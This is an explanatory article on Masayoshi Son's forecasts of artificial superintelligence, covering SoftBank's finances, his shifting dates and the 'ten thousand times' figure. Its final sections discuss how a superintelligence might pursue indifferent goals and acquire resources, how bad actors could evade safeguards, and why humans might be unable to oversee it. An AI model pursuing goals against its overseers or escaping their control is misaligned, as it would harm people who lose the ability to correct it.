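# Masayoshi Son's forecasts of artificial superintelligence

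## Masayoshi Son, SoftBank and his forecasts before 2023

Masayoshi Son, born in 1957, is a Japanese entrepreneur and investor who founded SoftBank in 1981 and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. The parent company, SoftBank Group Corp., is usually called SoftBank; SoftBank Corp. is its separately listed Japanese telecoms subsidiary. Since 2023 Son has told shareholders that artificial superintelligence, which he defines as ten thousand times smarter than a human, is coming, and he has committed tens of billions of dollars to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He was forecasting machines smarter than people well before 2023, with different dates and numbers.

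Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across almost all intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond human ability. Neither term has an agreed test, and usage changes over time. Son (2024) wrote in *CEO Message*, his annual letter to shareholders, that AGI would be only as great as a human genius. SoftBank's *Management Policy and Priority Issues to Address* (2026) defines ASI as AI that surpasses "the collective intelligence of humanity". This is a higher standard than surpassing any one person, since a machine could outperform every individual scientist but not all of them working together.

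### How SoftBank makes and loses money

SoftBank is a holding company with controlling stakes in some businesses and minority stakes in others. It prospers when those stakes rise in value, so its sales are a poor measure of its performance. *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) reported that sales for July to September 2026 rose 16 percent to ¥2.2 trillion, but that SoftBank made a net loss of ¥1.1 trillion, compared with a profit of ¥2.5 trillion a year earlier. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) attributed $3.7 billion of the $7 billion loss to charges on power equipment for data centers, and also cited falling valuations at holdings such as Coupang, an online retailer. SoftBank usually records a fall in the value of such a holding as a loss, and a rise as a gain, even though no cash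 has left or entered the company.

Son therefore judges the company by its net asset value (NAV), which he says he checks every day. NAV is the value of SoftBank's shareholdings minus its net debt, which is its debt less its cash. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is net debt divided by the value of the shareholdings.

Suppose a company owns shares worth ¥100 and has net debt of ¥20, so its NAV is ¥80 and its LTV is 20 percent. If the shares fall by 30 percent, to ¥70, the debt stays at ¥20, so NAV falls by 37.5 percent, to ¥50, and LTV rises to almost 29 percent. The company can lower its LTV to about 17 percent (10 divided by 60) by selling ¥10 of shares and repaying half its debt. NAV is still ¥50, but the company has sold at the low price and will own fewer shares if the price recovers.

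SoftBank's policy is to keep its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) below 25 percent in normal times and never above 35 percent. According to SoftBank's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026), at the end of June 2026 it had holdings worth ¥83.11 trillion and net debt of ¥10.81 trillion, for a net asset value of ¥72.30 trillion and an LTV of 13.0 percent. The holdings could lose nearly half their value before LTV passed 25 percent. But the official ratio somewhat understates SoftBank's borrowing, because it leaves out loans secured on its Arm and SoftBank Corp. shares and a similar contract on its T-Mobile shares, and subtracts the same amounts from the value of the holdings. Adding these amounts back to both debt and holdings raises LTV to a little under 18 percent.

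Arm, the British chip designer, made up 60 percent of the holdings that day. Another 23 percent was in the second Vision Fund, the investment fund through which SoftBank owns its OpenAI stake. Because the holdings are so concentrated, NAV can change very quickly. SoftBank's *Fiscal 2025 in review* gives ¥40.1 trillion for the end of March 2026, so NAV rose by four-fifths in three months. SoftBank's own shares peaked in June and had lost more than half their value by November.

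The stock market has long priced SoftBank well below its NAV. At the end of June a share cost ¥5,963, against NAV per share of ¥12,686. Part of the gap exists because NAV is calculated without deducting the tax SoftBank would owe if it sold its holdings. The rest probably reflects doubt about whether the valuations will last and what Son will do with the money.

### His record as an investor

According to The Japan Times (2019), Son started out in software distribution, in a cramped office in Fukuoka with two part-time employees. He made his most famous investment in 2000, when he put $20 million into Alibaba, then a small Chinese internet company. SoftBank later bought more shares, and its stake was worth $132 billion in 2018. It had sold most of the stake by 2023.

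The dot-com crash came in 2000, the same year as the Alibaba purchase. SoftBank's market value had reached ¥20 trillion, based on unrealized gains in other companies' shares rather than its own earnings, according to The Shashi's *Shrinking the balance sheet through the dot-com crash (2000)*. About 99 percent of that value then disappeared, according to Market Realist's *Meet the man who was once richer than Bill Gates* (2024), and SoftBank sold holdings to cut its debt. The Next Web's *SoftBank briefly became Japan's most valuable company* reports that SoftBank briefly topped the Japanese market by value in June 2026, for the first time since February 2000.

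SoftBank bought Arm in September 2016 for ¥3.3 trillion, or $32 billion, at around 40 percent above the market price. Critics thought this far too much. By June 2024, after Arm's stock-market listing, Son counted a return of ¥24.6 trillion, mostly in shares that SoftBank still held. It was a very good investment, and it was also one he had tried to get rid of: in 2020 he agreed to sell Arm to the chipmaker Nvidia, and the deal collapsed in 2022 because regulators objected. (Son's answer is that the sale would have made SoftBank a major shareholder in Nvidia, which is true, and that he would still rather have Arm.)

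The first Vision Fund, launched in 2017 with about $100 billion to invest in technology companies, did much worse. Its best-known failure was WeWork, the office-rental company. The Vision Fund business lost ¥3.5 trillion in the year to March 2022. In the next quarter, SoftBank as a whole made a record net loss of ¥3.16 trillion. Fortune (2022) reported that the Vision Fund segment lost ¥2.33 trillion in that quarter and that SoftBank's shares were close to their price before the fund began.

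The fund had also owned a stake in Nvidia, which it sold in early 2019. By June 2024 Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. The sale is hard to reconcile with the view that Son's record shows foresight about AI. He had been telling audiences for more than two years that chips would become more intelligent than people, yet his fund sold its stake in the company whose chips went on to train most of the large AI models.

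### The photograph of 1975

Son traces his belief in artificial superintelligence (ASI) to a photograph of a microcomputer chip that he saw in a magazine in January 1975, when he was 17 and living in San Francisco. In SoftBank's *It all began with a photo*, a letter to shareholders dated June 2025, he writes that he could not stop crying when he saw it. He cut it out and slept with it under his pillow. He writes that it felt like the moment when humanity began "creating something more intelligent than itself", and that he has believed in ASI for the 50 years since.

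Son wrote the letter half a century after the event. An online biography, *Masayoshi Son*, gives his age as 19 when he saw the chip and reports a more ordinary conclusion, that computers would set off the next commercial revolution. The story is evidence of how Son in 2025 remembered his younger self, though the picture may well have mattered a great deal to him. The story contains no date or quantity that could have turned out right or wrong.

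### The "brain computer" of 2010

Firmer evidence begins on 25 June 2010, when Son presented a plan for SoftBank's next 30 years after the annual shareholders' meeting. The talk lasted two hours, and Quartz counted 133 pages of slides. *SoftBank Next 30-Year Vision* (Son, 2010) preserves the slides.

Son's argument compares brains with chips. He estimates that a human brain has about 30 billion cells and treats each one as a switch that is either on or off, like a transistor. The number of transistors on a chip had been growing exponentially, and he assumed that it would keep growing a millionfold every 30 years, or doubling every 18 months. A chip would then have more transistors than the brain has cells by 2018. By 2040 it would have 3 quadrillion, or 100,000 times the brain's count, and after a century the multiple would be 10 to the power of 20. SoftBank would use this hardware to help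 "bring brain computer to life", meaning a machine that collects its own data and works out its own algorithms rather than relying on a programmer as ordinary computers do.

Son was about right on when a chip would have as many transistors as the brain has cells. Nvidia's largest chip had about 21 billion transistors in 2017 and 54 billion in 2020. His step from transistors to intelligence is much weaker. A brain cell connects to thousands of others and does much more than switch on and off, so equal numbers of cells and transistors do not imply equal abilities. The comparison also leaves out software, which is what would distinguish Son's "brain computer" from any other machine.

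In 2010 Son gave no single date for the arrival of the brain computer. The slides place it in the part of the talk about the next 300 years. But that November, SiliconANGLE's *Softbank's Son on the Future of Thinking Machines* (2010) summarized an interview in which he expected machines resembling humans in perception, emotion and function within 20 or 30 years, so between 2030 and 2040. SoftBank also publishes the vision as continuous prose, in which Son imagines that people 300 years from now will take brain computers for granted. That text is less reliable evidence of what he said in 2010, because SoftBank has edited it since (it mentions that Twitter is now X) and it gives two incompatible figures for chips around the year 2100.

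On one slide, SoftBank says it differs from futurists because it "works to turn our vision into reality". The forecast was part of a business plan that aimed to make SoftBank one of the world's ten most valuable companies within 30 years, with a market value of ¥200 trillion. SoftBank was worth about ¥34 trillion at the end of June 2026, the month its shares peaked.

### The Barcelona speech of 2017

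On 27 February 2017, in a keynote at the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's annual trade show in Barcelona, Son predicted that machines would overtake people within 30 years, by about 2047. Futurism noted that he had made the same prediction in 2016 at ARM TechCon, Arm's conference. The Japan Times (2017) reported that he told the Barcelona audience "I really believe this" and said the growth in computing power was "why I acquired ARM". He joked that the chips in people's shoes would be smarter than their owners.

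Journalists in the hall reported different figures for how much smarter computers would be. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, wrote that a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human. The Japan Times reported that Son predicted an IQ of 10,000 for a single chip. Reuters (2017) and Total Telecom (2017) also gave 10,000 and compared it with the human average of 100, which makes the multiple 100. Son used the same two numbers in Saudi Arabia that October, according to Liao (2017), in *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years*. Pressman's multiple of 1,000 is therefore almost certainly a mistake.

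Even the correct figure, an IQ of 10,000, does not measure anything. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, and no test could produce it. IQ scores also can't be compared as ratios, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70. Son's number amounts to a vivid way of saying "vastly smarter". It also differs from his later claim, which uses the same figure, because an IQ of 10,000 is a hundred times the human average and he now speaks of ten thousand times.

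Son's reasoning had changed little since 2010. Total Telecom reported that he repeated that transistors would outnumber brain cells by 2018, and called what would follow over 30 years "the birth of super intelligence". By his account, then, the hardware would match the brain almost three decades before a machine clearly surpassed it, and he did not explain how he arrived at that gap.

Son also made a more testable forecast in the speech, which got less attention. He said Arm would deliver about a trillion chips for the "Internet of things", meaning everyday objects with a network connection, over the next 20 years, an average of 50 billion a year. SoftBank reported that total shipments of Arm-based chips of every kind had reached about 287 billion by the end of 2023 and more than 325 billion by June 2025. Shipments between those dates therefore averaged roughly 25 billion a year, half the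 necessary rate, though they could still speed up before 2037.

The date in Son's main forecast moved later between 2010 and 2017. In late 2010 he expected human-like machines in 20 or 30 years, and in 2017 he expected smarter-than-human machines in 30 years, though the different descriptions make the two forecasts hard to compare exactly. In October 2017 he was more cautious about when computers would overtake brains, saying only that it would happen "in this century for sure". In 2024 he told shareholders to expect superintelligence in about ten years.

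## The forecasts of 2023 to 2026 and the figure of ten thousand

Son gave his first dated forecast of AGI on 4 October 2023 in Tokyo, at SoftBank World, the company's annual conference for business customers. He predicted AGI within ten years and introduced a second stage, ASI, which he expected in 20. He has since brought the ASI date forward twice, by about nine years in June 2024 and by about seven more in June 2026. Between those changes, he continued to forecast ASI in roughly ten years. The table lists his forecasts, with the years they imply in brackets.

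| Date | Occasion | AGI | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | SoftBank World | Within 10 years (by 2033) | In 20 years (2043) |
| 21 June 2024 | Shareholders' meeting | Three to five years (2027–2029) | About ten years (2034) |
| 21 June 2024 | Letter to shareholders | "Less than ten years" (by 2034) | About ten years (2034) |
| 3 October 2024 | SoftBank World | Two to three years (2026–2027) | Within ten years (by 2034) |
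| 29 October 2024 | Conference in Riyadh | – | By 2035 |
| February 2025 | Launch event with OpenAI, Tokyo | "Much earlier" than two to three years | – |
| August 2025 | Press profile | – | In ten years (2035) |
| Early June 2026 | CNBC interview | – | In the next two years (by 2028) |
| 24 June 2026 | Letter to shareholders | – | In his 70s (2027–2037) |
| October 2026 | Blackstone podcast | – | No date |

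### How the dates moved

Press reports of the 2023 speech differ on when Son expected AGI. Maruccia's *SoftBank CEO says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be here* gave the year as 2030. Reuters reported "within 10 years", as did *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）*, a profile of Son by Kita City, a Tokyo local authority, which quotes the speech in Japanese. The 2030 date is therefore probably a mistake. Son told the audience he thought he was the only person who expected AGI within a decade, but Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said that May that it might be a decade away or less.

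Eight months later, Son told shareholders that AGI was three to five years away and ASI about ten (Robson, 2024, *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*). In a letter he signed the same day, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024), he forecast AGI in "less than ten years". The two statements are compatible, but the letter's forecast for AGI is much looser.

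Son's ASI forecast then hardly changed for more than a year. Benzinga's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son Predicts Artificial Superintelligence Within A Decade* (2024) reported the forecast he gave at the October 2024 conference, and Bridge's *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* reported the one he gave in Riyadh later that month. In August 2025 he still put ASI ten years away, according to Newsio's *SoftBank founder Son makes his biggest bet*. Meanwhile, he had moved his AGI forecast closer. In February 2025 he said AGI would arrive "much earlier" than the two to three years he had last given, according to Boorghani's *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son says AGI will arrive ‘much earlier’ than he thought*.

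In early June 2026 Son told CNBC that ASI was coming "in the next two years". Quartz (2026) reported his explanation that he had privately expected it in four years when he announced ten in 2024. He had been "trying to be conservative because people get shocked", according to Fanatical Futurist (2026).

Four years from mid-2024 and two years from June 2026 are both mid-2028, so by his own account Son did not change his mind in those two years and only stopped padding the figure. But in the 2024 letter he told shareholders "my view is" that ASI would come in about ten years. Either he misstated his view in the letter or he now remembers himself as bolder than he was. Nobody can score a forecast that was disclosed two years late, so it is fair to hold him to the ten years he gave in public in 2024.

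Son (2026) did not repeat the two-year forecast in his next letter to shareholders, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*. He gave neither a year nor a multiple, and wrote of "bringing ASI to life" in his 70s. In July, he spoke of 2040 as "the world of superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). He may have meant that ASI would be long established by then, which would fit an arrival in 2028.

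In October 2026 the host of a podcast from the investment firm Blackstone asked Son whether his timetable, ten thousand times smarter within ten years, had sped up. According to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the conversation, Son answered that an AI a thousand times smarter would without question be highly intelligent, however one defines it, and would start to innovate. He gave no date, and he said a thousand rather than his usual ten thousand, though he may only have been speaking loosely. He also retold the story of the 1975 photograph, this time adding that he had expected microprocessors to need about 50 years to outdo the human brain. He called that forecast exactly right, although in 2017 he was still giving the date as 2047.

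### How AGI is supposed to become ASI

In 2024 Son expected ASI to come from a network of AGI models. Companies would build the models, each about as capable as a human genius. The models would then stimulate one another and so improve faster than any could alone, until the network was ten thousand times as intelligent as a person. Newsio (2024) reported that he compared the models to neurons in a brain.

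The comparison is weaker than it looks. A single neuron cannot think, so a brain's intelligence must come largely from how its neurons connect. But a single AGI model could already do what a genius does, so a network of them would be more like a very large research institute than a brain. An institute achieves more than its members would alone, but its output does not grow in proportion to headcount, because people duplicate work and share blind spots. Models trained on much the same data probably share even more blind spots.

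In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month. This is the best evidence for Son's idea and is close to what he described. It is evidence of what a large team of models can do in four days, but not that the team was ten thousand times as smart as a mathematician.

By June 2026 Son was describing a different mechanism, in which each model would produce a smarter successor and human engineers would eventually be unable to keep up. He told CNBC he had learned from OpenAI's staff that "a model is designing" a future model. This process had partly begun. Quartz reported that OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models but pointed out that its engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more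 than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its codebase but could not yet design its successor unaided.

Whether such a loop reaches ten thousand times human intelligence depends on how much each generation gains. If the first model is level with a human and each successor is twice as smart as the last, it takes 13 or 14 generations. Fitting those into two years would require a new generation about every eight weeks. If instead the first successor is 50 percent smarter, the next 25 percent smarter than that, and the gain keeps halving, the models never pass 2.4 times human intelligence. Son has given no figure for the gain per generation, so his argument is compatible with either outcome.

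### The goldfish

Son came closest to deriving the number in his 2023 speech. He showed the audience a picture of a goldfish and asked whether it could learn what "abc" means. Later he said that a goldfish has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human, so if ASI was ten thousand times more intelligent than people, rather than ten times, people would be to ASI what goldfish are to people. Lee and Hotham (2025) report in *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* that he used the comparison again in December 2025, when he told South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, "We will become fish." The president laughed and said he was now a bit concerned.

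A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a ten-thousandth of that is roughly 9 million, a plausible number for a small fish. But Son had already stated his figure when he brought in the neuron counts, so the comparison illustrates the size of the gap he predicted and isn't evidence for it.

As in 2010, Son counted only hardware, though he told the same audience that intelligence also depends on learning. Neuron count alone does not determine intelligence, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person.

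### Ten thousand times what?

Son has also changed his baseline. In 2023 he forecast that AGI would be ten times the sum of all human intelligence, and ASI ten thousand times that sum. In 2024 he used the intelligence of one person instead, with AGI at one to ten times that level and ASI at ten thousand times.

Reports differ on whose intelligence Son was comparing ASI with. Fortune (2024) compared it with the most intelligent person on the planet, while Bridge compared it with "a human brain". In Wallstreetcn's translation of the June 2024 speech, *Masayoshi Son SoftBank Shareholders Meeting Latest Speech* (2024), Son put ASI at "100 times or even 10,000 times" human intelligence, so the multiple was also uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

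Not all of his colleagues followed him. In October 2024 Junichi Miyakawa, president of SoftBank Corp., still defined AGI as ten times the intelligence of humanity, according to SoftBank's *AI Will Drive Value Creation* (2024). SoftBank's earlier explainer for customers, *How AGI Differs from Traditional AI* (2023), described AGI as merely human-like.

If intelligence added up the way weight does, 8 billion people would have 8 billion times as much of it as one person. The AGI Son described in 2023 would then equal 80 billion people, making it 8 million times as intelligent as the ASI he described in 2024, which would equal only 10,000. The intelligence he attributed to ASI would also have fallen by a factor of 8 billion between the two speeches. Son therefore forecast a much less intelligent ASI as well as an earlier one, and it is misleading to say that he simply brought its date forward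 by nine years.

Intelligence does not add up like this. A crowd of average chess players voting on moves does not play like a grandmaster. But dropping the assumption does not help Son, because "the sum of all human intelligence" then has no definite size, and neither does ten times that sum.

IQ cannot serve as the missing unit, because its scores only rank people. To say that one thing is ten thousand times another, you need a scale with a true zero and equal steps, such as weight or money. Miyakawa told the 2024 conference that methods like IQ tests would soon be unable to measure AI's intelligence. He was probably right, but neither he nor Son has suggested another method.

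Taken at face value, the forecasts imply very fast growth. AI News (2024) reported that in June 2024 Son forecast AI up to ten times as intelligent as humans by 2030 and ten thousand times as intelligent by 2035. Going from ten to ten thousand in five years is a thousandfold rise, or about fourfold a year. The 2023 forecast spread the same rise over ten years, which is a doubling each year. The two-year forecast of June 2026 requires growth of about 32-fold a year if AI was already ten times as smart as a person, and 100-fold a year if it was only as smart as a person.

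Some measures of AI do give meaningful ratios. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This ratio is meaningful because computing power has a zero and a unit.

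Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace held, it would pass ten thousand times the experts' level in late 2029, more than a year after Son's latest date. Even that would not prove him right, because the test covers one skill in one field and the trend is less than a year old. Efficiency of this kind also has a ceiling. If an expert needs 50 equally costly experiments to solve a task, no AI can be more than 50 times as efficient, because any solution needs at least one experiment.

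### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

None of Son's public dates for ASI has passed, and the earliest is mid-2028. His AGI forecasts can be checked sooner. The two-to-three-year window he gave in October 2024 opened two months ago. In February 2025 he said AGI would come "much earlier" than that, so by his forecast it should already be here or be very close.

In mathematics there is a good case that AI has met the standard in Son's 2024 letter, a machine as great as a human genius. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since 1859, that Alpöge had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month. But AGI is supposed to cover almost all intellectual tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance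 on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The February 2025 forecast therefore looks somewhat early, and the 2023 forecast of AGI within ten years now looks cautious, at least if AGI means matching people and not being ten times as capable as all of humanity.

Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. The writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of near-term AI predictions about matters such as test results and revenue. Professional forecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, and AI experts had also expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These results weaken the case for dismissing Son's dates on the grounds that AI moves slowly, but they have no bearing on the figure of ten thousand.

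People who responded directly to Son mostly questioned his record or temperament. Colquhoun (2023), in *Awakening the AGI God*, answered the first forecast by recalling Son's losses in the dot-com crash and his many failed investments. Reuters noted that his predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true but those about the Internet of things had not. Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son* found "a dash of delusion" in his 2026 shareholders' meeting. These are fair reasons for caution about Son, but they don't address how fast AI will improve.

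Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, came closer to a rival forecast, but he said only that AGI would come in his lifetime, speaking by video at the 2023 conference. In their account of Son's meeting with President Lee in December 2025, Lee and Hotham wrote that scientists still considered ASI a long way off.

### The billion agents

Since 2023, Son has made one promise about AI whose deadline has clearly passed. In July 2025 he told corporate customers that SoftBank would put a billion AI agents to work by the end of that year, according to Tech Edition's *SoftBank plans a billion AI agents to boost workers like ‘thousand-armed deities’* (2025). An agent here means a program that pursues a task with little or no instruction. The agents would run on OpenAI's technology and would improve and copy themselves, turning each employee into a "thousand-armed deity". At a thousand agents each,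 a billion would serve a million employees, far more than SoftBank has.

In his June 2026 letter, six months after the deadline, Son praised agents "working day and night" but did not say how many SoftBank was running. That omission does not show that the company missed the target. The target was also strange, because software that can copy itself can reach a billion copies without doing any useful work. To show that it kept the promise, SoftBank would need to publish how many agents were in regular use at the end of 2025, what it counted as an agent, and what work the agents did.

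## What Son says superintelligence is for and how dangerous it is

Son says the purpose of superintelligence is to make people happy. SoftBank's corporate philosophy is "Information Revolution—Happiness for everyone", and he presents ASI as the latest way to achieve it. He has warned several times that ASI could be dangerous, but he opposes any slowdown in building it.

### The mission in his letters to shareholders

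Son writes in his 2024 letter that he had a crisis of confidence in the autumn of 2022, a year of record losses for SoftBank. In June 2024, he told shareholders that he had cried because he was getting old and had not "done anything yet", as Daniel (2024) reported in *CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence*. He recovered when he realized that SoftBank's mission was "the evolution of humanity", which ASI would accomplish. "I think I was born to realize ASI," he told the shareholders.

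Son seems to use "evolution" to mean the progress of tools and ideas, not biological change. He describes this progress as occasionally advanced by people like Leonardo and Einstein, and expects ASI to continue it much faster. Some of his examples come from his own family, as his father had died of cancer the year before and his mother had suffered a stroke. He writes that AGI might not solve such diseases, because it only substitutes for human intelligence, but that ASI surely could find ways to prevent them. He also writes that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level.

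About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so cutting that to a ten-thousandth would leave about 120 deaths. Son gives no reason to expect such a large fall. He seems to have divided accidents by the number of times smarter he expects superintelligence to be than humans. But many road deaths come from bad roads and old vehicles, which would cost money to replace even with better planning. His case is stronger in medicine, where ignorance is a large part of the problem, though doctors would still have to test new treatments on patients, which can take years.

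In SoftBank's 2025 letter, Son turned the mission into a corporate aim. He wants SoftBank to become the world's "No.1 ASI platform provider" within ten years. He uses "platform provider" to mean a company at the core of an industry, like Google or Apple, whose profitability rises as it grows. He expects a small number of ASI leaders to generate value worth at least 5 percent of world GDP by then, or about ¥1,300 trillion, with profit margins approaching 50 percent.

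This aim does not follow from the mission. Humanity could benefit from ASI whether or not SoftBank owned any of it, and a 50 percent margin means that customers pay twice what a service costs to provide. Son partly anticipates this objection in his 2026 letter, where he sets a target of ¥1 quadrillion for SoftBank's NAV in 2042. He writes that he is not pursuing money and that his father would scold him if he were. He may well be sincere, but he sets no numerical target for disease or accidents.

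Son also describes ASI most fully in the 2026 letter. He calls it "a tool, a colleague, and a partner" that will tutor students, assist researchers and, in robot form, work in places too dangerous for people. He does not believe it will replace humans. These words describe quite different relationships, though, because a colleague, unlike a tool, has aims of its own and can refuse a request. Lee and Hotham reported that six months earlier, in Seoul, he had compared ASI's relationship with people to people's relationship with their pets. That comparison implies that people would have much less control over ASI than they have over a tool.

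Son now writes that ASI must be "guided by wisdom" and work in harmony with human morality. If that is part of the definition, ASI cannot turn out badly, because a machine ten thousand times smarter than a person but indifferent to people would not count as ASI, though it would be just as dangerous. Son does not keep to this strict definition. He writes that humanity will be richer, freer and happier "if ASI is used in the right way", which implies that it could also be used in the wrong way.

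### The goldfish and the critics

In his October 2023 speech, Son applied the goldfish comparison both to humanity beside ASI and to people who resist AI. Fortune's *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) reports that he asked the audience, "Do you want to be a goldfish?" and compared telling people not to use AI to telling them not to drive a car or use electricity. He was still impatient with critics in July 2026, when, as Newsday (2026) reported, he told executives in Tokyo, "Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward," an image of an insult that lands on the person who delivers it.

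Son's two uses of the goldfish comparison are hard to combine. If ASI is ten thousand times smarter than any human, people who embrace it are goldfish too, though it may treat them well. Son has a fair point about competition, since a company that refuses useful software will probably lose to one that adopts it. But this is a reason to use the AI that exists, and someone can use it every day and still doubt that anyone should build a far more powerful version soon.

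### What he has said about danger

Son discussed the risks in an interview with the CNN journalist Richard Quest in Riyadh in October 2024. In the translated transcript, Wallstreetcn's *Super AI will be 10,000 times smarter than the human brain* (2024), he says that superintelligence could be very dangerous without regulation, and that people should regulate it as they regulate cars. When Quest asked about countries or individuals who might want to build harmful AI, Son replied that perhaps 1 percent of people are bad, and that they would not have the hundreds of billions of dollars a malicious superintelligence would cost.

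In the 2025 letter, Son worried more about the AI's character than about who owned it. He wrote that superintelligence alone was not enough, and that an AI that surpassed humans without empathy "could pose significant risks". But he did not believe AI was "that foolish", because humanity had created and nurtured it. That December he told South Korea's president that people should move beyond controlling, teaching and managing AI and consider how to live in harmony with it, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets with Chairman Masayoshi Son on December 5*. He also said that people need not fear being eaten, because "ASI does not eat protein".

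Son gave his starkest warning in Kyoto on 4 October 2026, at an event alongside an international science forum. He said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries had to build trust and work together to control the threat. "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human," he added (The Business Times, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son has rare cautionary note on AI safety*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (2026), Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic and connected it with recent security breaches by AI models.

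Son had called unregulated superintelligence very dangerous two years before this warning, so it was less of a departure than the headlines suggested. His appeal to governments was new, and the setting shows how far they were from answering it. Son shared the stage with Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, who was launching a 17-country declaration on speeding up science. The initial list of countries did not include China. In the same speech, Son repeated his forecast that AI and machines would make up at least 20 percent of the world economy by 2040, according to 报刊文摘's *孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”* (2026).

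Blackstone released its podcast with Son within about ten days of the Kyoto speech, though he may have recorded it earlier. According to 华尔街见闻, Son said he did not favor slowing down, because technological progress was the solution to AI's dangers. He said society would need rules like those that require drivers to stop at red lights and not drink. It would also need to defend against cyberattacks with technology and teach AI agents what is wrong, so that they become good-hearted as well as powerful.

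### Would bad actors lack the money?

Son's argument in Riyadh depends on ASI staying expensive. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of building a system fell at that rate, a $300 billion system would cost about $1.8 billion after two years and less than $140 million after three. Many governments and some criminal groups could afford that.

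Epoch AI measured the cost of running models, and the cost of building them may fall more slowly. But running costs matter a great deal to Son's argument, because a malicious person could rent a system and evade its safeguards, or steal a copy, without building one. The capital barrier also would not stop hostile states, which Quest had asked about and which can raise hundreds of billions of dollars.

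Son could best reply that bad actors would always be behind, because by the time they could afford a given system, everyone else would have a much stronger one for defense. This could work well for computer security, where a stronger AI might find and repair flaws before a weaker one could exploit them. The argument is weaker for attacks that are much easier to launch than to stop, such as the release of an engineered virus, because a lead of two or three years may not be enough. In Kyoto, Son took the possibility of superintelligence in the wrong hands seriously, but he did not explain whether the barrier still applied.

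### Would greater intelligence bring kindness?

When Son writes that AI is not "that foolish", he treats a lack of empathy as a kind of stupidity that a sufficiently intelligent machine would outgrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence in his sense is skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and that skill does not determine the goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the score a chess program maximizes, the program will look for ways to lose as skillfully as it looked for ways to win.

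Bostrom also argued that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources. Son overlooks this when he jokes about protein. ASI would not need to eat people, but it would need electricity. Son estimated in Riyadh that it would take 400 gigawatts of data-center power, close to the average demand of the United States. His comparison with pets also offers little reassurance, because people are kind to some goldfish but eat far more fish than they keep.

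In Son's defense, Bostrom's thesis is that a cruel or indifferent superintelligence is possible, not that one is likely. Companies train AI on human writing and human feedback, so its goals are not a random draw from all possible goals, and Son's remark that humanity nurtured AI can be read as a short version of this argument. But the argument makes an AI's kindness depend on its training rather than its intelligence, and training can go wrong. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

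Son's call on the podcast to teach AI goodness also assumes that intelligence alone won't make it good. This is hard to reconcile with his advice in Seoul to move beyond teaching and controlling AI, although both remarks come from translations. Perhaps he meant that people should teach today's agents and live in harmony with the ASI that comes later. If so, the teaching has to succeed before AI surpasses the people teaching it, because people who aren't smart enough to build a model will also find it hard to check what it has learned. Son expects human engineers to fall behind as soon as OpenAI's next model, according to Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* (2026).

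### Do traffic rules suit a superintelligence?

People worked out many of the rules of the road from accidents. A car killed a pedestrian in Britain in 1896, and the country didn't set a legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol until 1967. Learning this way was slow, but it worked, because each crash harmed only a few people and left everyone else free to study the pattern and change the law. If ASI is as powerful as Son predicts, a single accident could be large enough to leave nobody able to change the rules afterward.

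Rules for ASI would also be hard to enforce. The police can catch a drunk driver because they are at least as capable as the driver, but by Son's own comparison, people regulating ASI would be like goldfish regulating humans. He suggests using good AI to guard against bad AI, which may be the only realistic method. But the guarding AI would have to be trustworthy, so somebody must first work out how to make a good AI.

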